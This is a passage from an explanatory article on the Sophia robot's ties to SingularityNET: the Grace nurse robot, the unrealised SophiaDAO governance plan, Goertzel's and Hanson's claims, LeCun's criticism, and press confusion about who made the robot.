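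Developers did much of this work by hand. Grace originally told only one joke. To increase that to four, according to Amante, they had to prevent repeats, add a pause before each punchline, and have the robot tell the patient when it had run out of jokes. Other routines covered a cognitive test, meditation and a quick medical check. Amante calls OpenCog Hyperon the robot's brain but describes its code as background, and the team wrote the interaction rules in other languages.

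Amante doesn't describe any step in which Grace found or paid an agent on the marketplace. This omission is better evidence than the same omission in a press release would be, because Amante worked on the software and had good reason to mention the employer's main product. It isn't conclusive, since Amante took no part in the robotics programming and could have missed a connection there. The report is also unreliable on history, since it credits Sophia to a collaboration with SingularityNET, which didn't exist when Hanson Robotics first activated the robot.

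Even Grace's languages may have come from Google. SingularityNET's chief operating officer, Adams, wrote in *Can a robot nurse bring us closer to the original AI dream* that the robot spoke English and Korean. UN News later repeated media reports that it understood more than 100 languages, in *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place*. Amante describes a rule that used Google's technology to identify the language and translate Grace's responses, which would explain the higher number.

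### SophiaDAO

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, puts its rules into smart contracts. Members vote with tokens, and the contracts carry out the result, such as a payment, without a manager's approval. Imran (2021), who was working with both organizations, described SophiaDAO that March as an "organizational guardianship" for Sophia. Members of the public would be able to help develop the robot's software.

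Hanson and colleagues planned three phases:

1. A conventional non-profit foundation contains the DAO. Three groups share its governance: the Guardians, the Academy and the Friends of Sophia, which anyone can join. Members have a significant say but not full control.
2. The human members take full control by democratic vote.
3. Sophia gets a majority of the voting tokens, and the humans' votes become advisory.

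The foundation was necessary because a pure DAO could not legally sign contracts or defend itself in court. The third phase would begin when the members, including appointed experts, judged from tests that Sophia had reached human-level intelligence, consciousness and similar qualities.

The founders claimed that a DAO "fundamentally solves" the principal-agent problem, in which the people running an organization act against the interests of those they are supposed to serve. The third phase is a good reason to doubt this, because someone would still have to write, update and host Sophia's software, and could influence how it voted. If the robot had held its majority in 2018, the scriptwriters would have controlled the organization. Waiting until Sophia passes tests of intelligence would help, but a very intelligent program can still depend on whoever runs its servers.

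The SophiaDAO post is also some of the best evidence about the original promise. In it, Hanson and colleagues proposed that SophiaDAO would deploy "mind agents" on SingularityNET. Putting Sophia's mind on the network was therefore still a plan more than three years after the token sale, and the organization meant to do it had not finished its legal paperwork. The post reviews the partnership and praises the robot's work on the "conference circuit" in 2017, but gives no example of Sophia using the marketplace. The founders were promoting the partnership, so they would surely have mentioned an example if there had been one.

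SophiaDAO seems never to have started operating, and it has no known token, vote or registered foundation. Amante still listed it among SingularityNET's projects in 2022. Hanson Robotics (2025) includes *The SophiaDAO Vision* in its website archive for September 2025, but next to a Reuters article from January 2021, so the company seems to have reposted old material.

### Joint work since 2022

Awakening Health kept appearing at events. AMMG (2022), which runs conferences on age management medicine, advertised an appearance by Grace and a talk by Goertzel in Denver that October. HA Convention's *Electronic Display* (2023) named Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET as the venture's partners. Grace was also on the guest list for a United Nations summit on AI that year. No evidence has surfaced that the planned mass production took place or that hospitals used Grace routinely.

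The two organizations also continued to present Sophia as a shared research project. A speaker biography from Rhodes House in Oxford describes research with the robot on machine consciousness and AGI as a collaboration among Hanson AI, SingularityNET and other institutions, but doesn't mention the marketplace.

In 2018 Goertzel had counted on OpenCog to help link Sophia to the network. In October 2023 his team was rewriting OpenCog as Hyperon, and the new version's connection to the network was still a plan. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that month that Hyperon programs would connect to other agents by translating their instructions into Rholang, a language for smart contracts, and exchanging secure messages through a related project called HyperCycle. For 2024, they planned to concentrate on hosting knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and to let AI services connect to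 Hyperon as it matured.

Sophia is still performing. *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* (Baterna, 2026) covers a June 2026 show of original songs, and *Meet Sophia the singing robot, as Hong Kong leads the way* (Ho, 2026) describes the robot as part of a wider trend in music. A concert is weak evidence of which software controls Sophia, because operators can prepare the words, tune and movements in advance. According to Riccio, Sophia had already performed Björk's "All Is Full of Love" at a Hong Kong festival in 2016, the year before SingularityNET existed.

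## How did the tie affect what each organisation claimed?

The best-known exaggeration about Sophia's mind is older than SingularityNET. On *The Tonight Show*, Hanson told the host, Jimmy Fallon, that the robot could see people, understand conversation and form relationships. According to Quartz, Fallon then asked if Sophia was "basically alive", and Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive."

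Sophia's segment with Jimmy Fallon aired on April 25, 2017, before Giacomelli's May visit, to which the founders trace SingularityNET. Page (2017), in *Jimmy Fallon Meets Snakebot, Sophia, and the eMotion Butterflies Robots*, wrote on April 26 that it had aired the night before, and NBC Boston's *‘Tonight': Fallon Plays ‘Rock, Paper, Scissors' With Sophia the Robot* (2017) appeared early that morning. The Verge later misidentified the host as Jimmy Kimmel.

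Fallon supplied the phrase, and it is hard to explain chatbots on a comedy show. But Hanson agreed with it right after seriously describing what the robot could do. Quartz thought Sophia was probably running as a chatbot that night. Goertzel told Quartz that in this mode the robot "doesn't understand everything she's saying".

### What Hanson and Goertzel said about Sophia

| Date | Speaker | Description of Sophia | SingularityNET at the time |
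| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2017 | Hanson | "basically alive" | Did not exist yet |
| November 2017 | Goertzel | "None of this is what I would call AGI" | Had announced the token sale three days earlier |
| January 2018 | Goertzel | "not human-level general intelligence" | Had sold its tokens weeks earlier |
| March 2018 | Hanson | "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction" | Was building the marketplace |
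| September 2018 | Hanson | Has "rudimentary understanding" in conversation | Was building the marketplace |

Hanson gave the March 2018 description to Riccio in an online meeting. He argued that a Sophia limited to what robots could do at the time could not "deliver the truth", because fiction could reach a greater truth. Riccio published the remark three years later, but Hanson Robotics also presents the same idea on its website, in a first-person text in Sophia's voice that describes the robot as partly a "science fiction character" and partly "real science".

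A careful reader of that page learns that some of Sophia is invented, but not which part. The same month, Riccio wrote a speech in which the robot said, "I am feeling a little bit more every day how to be alive." The line was character writing, but an audience had no way to tell that it wasn't a research result.

Hanson also presented Sophia as a child. ArtsJournal (2018) carried a July profile in which he portrayed the robot as an infant slowly learning the ways of society and said he expected it to become conscious one day. This portrayal meant that a technical failure could make the robot seem more alive. Riccio explains that audiences found Sophia's pauses and wrong answers endearing because it was supposedly only a few years old and "still learning".

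Goertzel's statements were much closer to the facts. According to the British Council, he once wrote on the Humanity+ blog that Sophia was "smarter than humans in some ways". This doesn't contradict his denials, since even a pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic, but a reader who didn't know the field could take it for a bigger claim. The denials reached a wide audience too. In May 2018, National Geographic repeated his statement "None of this is what I would call AGI" next to Di Sturco's photographs.

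### Goertzel's defense of the illusion

That quotation comes from The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (November 10, 2017). Goertzel said it was "not ideal" that some people thought Sophia had AGI, but he saw advantages in the misunderstanding and gave three arguments for it.

He first argued that it was a smaller mistake to think AGI had already arrived than to think it never would. He expected AGI in five to ten years, so the first belief would be early by only that long, while the second would never become true. The argument works if you accept his forecast, which looks better now than it did to most people then. The early end of his range passed in 2022 and the late end is November 2027. AI has improved very quickly since he made the forecast, although the progress came from large neural networks and not from the software in Sophia.

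But Goertzel compared two false beliefs and left out the true one, that AGI didn't exist yet but might come soon. He could have just told people that, as he did in the same interview. Someone could also be right that AGI is close but wrong that Sophia is a sign of it. Being wrong about Sophia matters more to someone deciding whether to book the robot, invest in its maker or buy a token that would supposedly improve its mind. The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot*, published the following January, called the argument "clever framing" because it made criticism of Sophia look like criticism of optimism about AI in general.

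Goertzel next argued that a face could convey what technical language couldn't. Audiences would be lost if he described how his logic engine pruned "backward chaining inference trees". (The engine starts from a possible conclusion, looks for facts that would support it, and drops lines of reasoning that seem unpromising.) If he showed them "a beautiful smiling robot face" instead, they would feel that AGI might be near.

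He was probably right about audiences, but they would have had the same feeling whatever software was behind the face. Sophia mostly ran on a script or a chatbot in public, so audiences couldn't judge the logic engine's progress from the robot's smile. Andrew Spielberg, a PhD student at MIT, told Quartz that Disney's mechanical Abraham Lincoln had less jarring facial expressions than Sophia, even though it couldn't hold a conversation. Plain words also worked better than Goertzel suggested. He told Quartz that the closest popular comparison to Sophia's dialogue system was Siri, which most people with a phone could understand.

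Last, he called it "obvious" that publicity helps a startup. Big technology companies were attracting most of the talent and interest in AI, he argued, and Sophia could draw attention, and therefore funding, to a smaller company. Riccio's figures support this. Sophia earned Hanson Robotics $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 per commercial, and before the pandemic four or five copies of the robot were touring at once. The argument explains why the company behaved as it did, but it doesn't show that the public benefited.

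Goertzel also had two startups to publicize. The Verge mentioned that he was building a "decentralized market for AI", but it named SingularityNET only in the photo credit and didn't mention that he had announced a token sale for it that week. Readers who could see how the attention might help a robot company wouldn't have learned from the article that it might also help sell $36 million worth of tokens the next month.

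The Verge also asked Goertzel about the phrase "basically alive". He replied that Hanson was a sculptor who wanted his sculptures to come alive, that he spoke from the heart, and that he never said anything purely for marketing. Riccio, who had worked with Hanson on and off since 2005, similarly describes him as a man who isn't driven by money but has "a bit of the anarchic showman in him". These accounts are a fair defence against the charge that Hanson lied, but viewers who believed him could still have been misled.

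### LeCun's attack and Goertzel's reply

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, attacked Sophia on Twitter on January 4, 2018, two weeks after the token sale. Ghosh reports in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* that LeCun was responding to an interview with the robot published by Business Insider in December. He told Business Insider that it was "complicit in this scam". LeCun wrote that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic, and suggested the names "Potemkin AI", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great, and "Wizard-of-Oz AI", after the man behind the curtain.

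Sophia's Twitter account replied that the robot was "a bit hurt" and that it did not pretend to be what it wasn't. The Verge pointed out that a person wrote the tweet, and at least one user asked whether the robot had. LeCun answered on Facebook on January 17, in a post that The Daily Dot quotes at length. He said that people were "being deceived" and that Sophia had "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says".

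Goertzel had meanwhile replied to the original tweet in Business Insider. He accused Facebook of using machine learning to spread Russian fake news to "everyone" and make them vote for Donald Trump, which Ghosh called an exaggeration. More seriously, he argued that nobody had built AGI. He said Facebook's and Google's systems were narrow AI, as were the programs in Sophia, so LeCun had no good reason to call one real and the other fake. He attributed the criticism to jealousy.

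This answer is reasonable about the technology, because Sophia did use AI, though of a modest kind. The robot used neural networks for tasks such as tracking faces, and experts who had read its open-source code told Quartz that it was best described as a chatbot with a face. LeCun's word in the Facebook post, "puppet", fits a scripted speech well but fits the chatbot less well, since no person chose each reply during the conversation.

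Goertzel's reply barely addressed LeCun's main complaint, which was about deception. The public had been told that Sophia had hurt feelings, and Facebook had made no such claim about its photo-tagging software. Goertzel said that he himself had never pretended Sophia was close to human intelligence. That matches his record, but Ghosh contrasted it with Hanson's description of Sophia as "basically alive". Goertzel also said that most people didn't care, and would relate to Sophia as a character even if someone told them it didn't understand. If he was right, Hanson Robotics would have lost nothing by telling audiences at every event that Sophia didn't understand.

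The company answered LeCun again in June 2018, this time through the robot. Riccio wrote a speech defending Sophia's AI for the robot to recite at the CogX conference in London, in a file titled "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun". He had the robot call each public appearance an experiment and ask what made an emotion true or false, since it clearly evoked emotions in the audience. That moved the question from whether Sophia felt anything to whether people did.

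Riccio admits that scripts undermine the claim that Sophia's AI works, and asks whether he was "complicit in the ruse". He answers that Sophia is a work of art and that judging it by the standards of advanced AI misses the point. That argument is convincing for appearances in theaters, but Hanson Robotics also sent the robot to speak about AI to NATO commanders and at the United Nations, where many listeners probably expected information.

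### Other critics

Kriti Sharma criticised sensational robots in a Fortune opinion piece on October 27, 2017, eleven days before SingularityNET announced the token sale. She argued that they made people fear a takeover and distracted from useful work on problems such as health care and transportation. In *Mama Mia It's Sophia* (2018), the roboticist Sharkey was more worried about hype that misled policymakers as well as the public.

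In *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (2018), AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson recounts that she was negotiating to speak at the World AI Show in Mauritius when the organizers announced Sophia as if it were a human speaker. She first refused to support "this kind of fraud". After the organizers sent a considerate reply, she set two conditions. They would have to say who had written the robot's speech, and one of its programmers would have to join the panel and take questions.

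She didn't go, because of the travel, but she heard afterwards that the organizers had told the audience the speech was completely scripted. She later appeared with Sophia at a banking event, where the organizers also disclosed the script. These two cases are good evidence that the public didn't have to choose between an illusion and an incomprehensible lecture, since the organizers explained the robot and still put it on stage.

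None of these critics mentioned the token. Futurism's 2018 article *You Have No Idea What Artificial Intelligence Really Does* came closest. It described Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET as Sophia's parents and blamed "the two companies' repeated publicity stunts" for adding to the hype. Hanson told Futurism that it was unfortunate when people thought Sophia could do more or less than it could, but that he didn't mind the benefits. Tomas Mikolov, who like LeCun worked at Facebook AI, compared such demonstrations to magic tricks. He worried that they made it harder to raise money for original research, and advised people to distrust any system they weren't allowed to try for themselves.

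Futurism had also contributed to this when it told readers, in a 2017 article about the token sale, that the robot "wants you to help her become smarter".

Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance* describes a philosophical article with a different view of who gained. The article calls Sophia's world tour a "political choreography" that promoted the market for social robots, benefiting technology companies and the governments that support them. On this view, the token was at most a minor factor.

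### How the press merged the two organizations

Sophia was more than a year older than SingularityNET, but reporters often misstated who had made the robot. Ghosh called SingularityNET "Sophia's creator" and Hanson its chairman. Human Rights Watch published a French photo caption saying that Hanson Robotics and SingularityNET had created the robot together.

The French caption probably resulted from a misunderstanding. The English caption names both organizations and includes the title "Chief Humanoid", which a translator could easily have misread as shared authorship. If so, SingularityNET's marketing led to a factual error, perhaps unintentionally.

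Reporters could have avoided the confusion. Bitcoin Magazine covered both organizations in 2017 and correctly named Hanson Robotics as the robot's developer.

The mix-up made the network look more experienced than it was. An anonymous writer on Steemit, a blogging site popular with coin buyers, told readers who had seen Sophia that "you already know" what Goertzel and his colleagues could do, and expected the token to "hold great value". The post is direct evidence that at least one person saw the robot as a reason to believe in the coin, but it doesn't show how buyers in general behaved.

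Sophia's reputation also helped a third company, Shivom, through its link to SingularityNET. Paris, writing on the technology site HackerNoon, called SingularityNET "the makers of Sophia's brain" in an interview with a Shivom executive. Shivom had just raised $35 million in its own token sale, for a genomics project, and was becoming a partner of SingularityNET.

The tie to SingularityNET meant that whenever someone pointed out that Sophia was a chatbot, Hanson Robotics could say that a better mind was on the way. According to Riccio, the writer Antoine Tardif argued in 2020 that Sophia could host any AI module, so nobody should be surprised if the robot eventually achieved true AGI. But any object with a computer inside could host such a module, so the argument depends entirely on someone building the AI.

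### Did the network cause the exaggeration?

The tie can't have caused the early claims. Besides "basically alive", these include the robot's notorious line about wanting to destroy humans, which had already been reported when Lee wrote about SingularityNET in 2017. Riccio says that the writer Audrey Brown produced such lines to attract the media, and that they worked. Goertzel's large predictions also predate the tie. In *Meet Sophia*, Yakowicz reported from a Web Summit in Lisbon, apparently the one in 2016, that Goertzel expected humanlike robots to surpass human intelligence, end hunger and poverty, and help people beat death.

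SingularityNET's appeal in November 2017 used a character that Hanson's writers had been developing for more than a decade. In 2006, Riccio wrote a monologue for Jules, an earlier Hanson robot, in which it described itself as "primitive now but evolving quickly" and asked for patience. By May 3, 2017, Sophia was asking an audience to "teach me so that I can grow", as GovTech reported from Singapore.

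Appearance fees are a simpler explanation than the AGI token for much of the later exaggeration. London Speaker Bureau Asia, a booking agency, advertises that Sophia "possesses superhuman intelligence", a stronger claim than even Hanson made. The agency earns money from bookings, not from the token.

Still, the token greatly increased the founders' financial interest in Sophia's fame. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, Hanson Robotics would have needed between 720 and 1,200 appearances to bring in $36 million. The founders' claims about the robot's current abilities did not grow after mid-2017, which suggests that this interest did not drive them. Hanson went from "basically alive" to "rudimentary understanding", and Goertzel denied that Sophia had AGI in the same week he announced the sale. Criticism may explain some of Hanson's restraint, since LeCun's attack came between his two statements.

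The sales pitch may also have encouraged modesty about what Sophia could already do. SingularityNET was asking for money to give Sophia a better mind, which made sense only if the robot didn't have one yet. Goertzel could therefore be honest about what Sophia was in 2017 without hurting the sale. The tie did add exaggeration about what Sophia would become and how soon, which nobody could check at the time.

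Citizenship is the clearest example of SingularityNET building on a claim about Sophia. The Next Web's *When you wish upon an algorithm* (2018) reported that Goertzel and SingularityNET were discussing a citizenship program for AI with the government of Malta. Goertzel told the outlet that Sophia's Saudi citizenship "wasn't my decision", though he had defended it to The Verge a year earlier. The Next Web raised the suspicion that he and Hanson were misleading people "to make a few bucks", but largely dropped it because Goertzel had worked on AGI for decades before it was fashionable. His long career is good evidence that he believed his own forecasts, but it is less relevant to whether Sophia was a fair way to advertise them.

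Goertzel didn't regret the attention. He told The Next Web that he couldn't complain if the world liked "shiny things", and estimated that human-level AI was five years away at best and 12 to 15 at worst. In the 2020 AI Podcast interview, he preferred to talk about Hanson, who "remains more interesting than his creation".

No later statement has surfaced in which Hanson withdraws the phrase "basically alive". His company still describes the robot as partly fictional. *Sophia the Robot* (2023), a biography published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, still presents it as both a science fiction character and a research platform.
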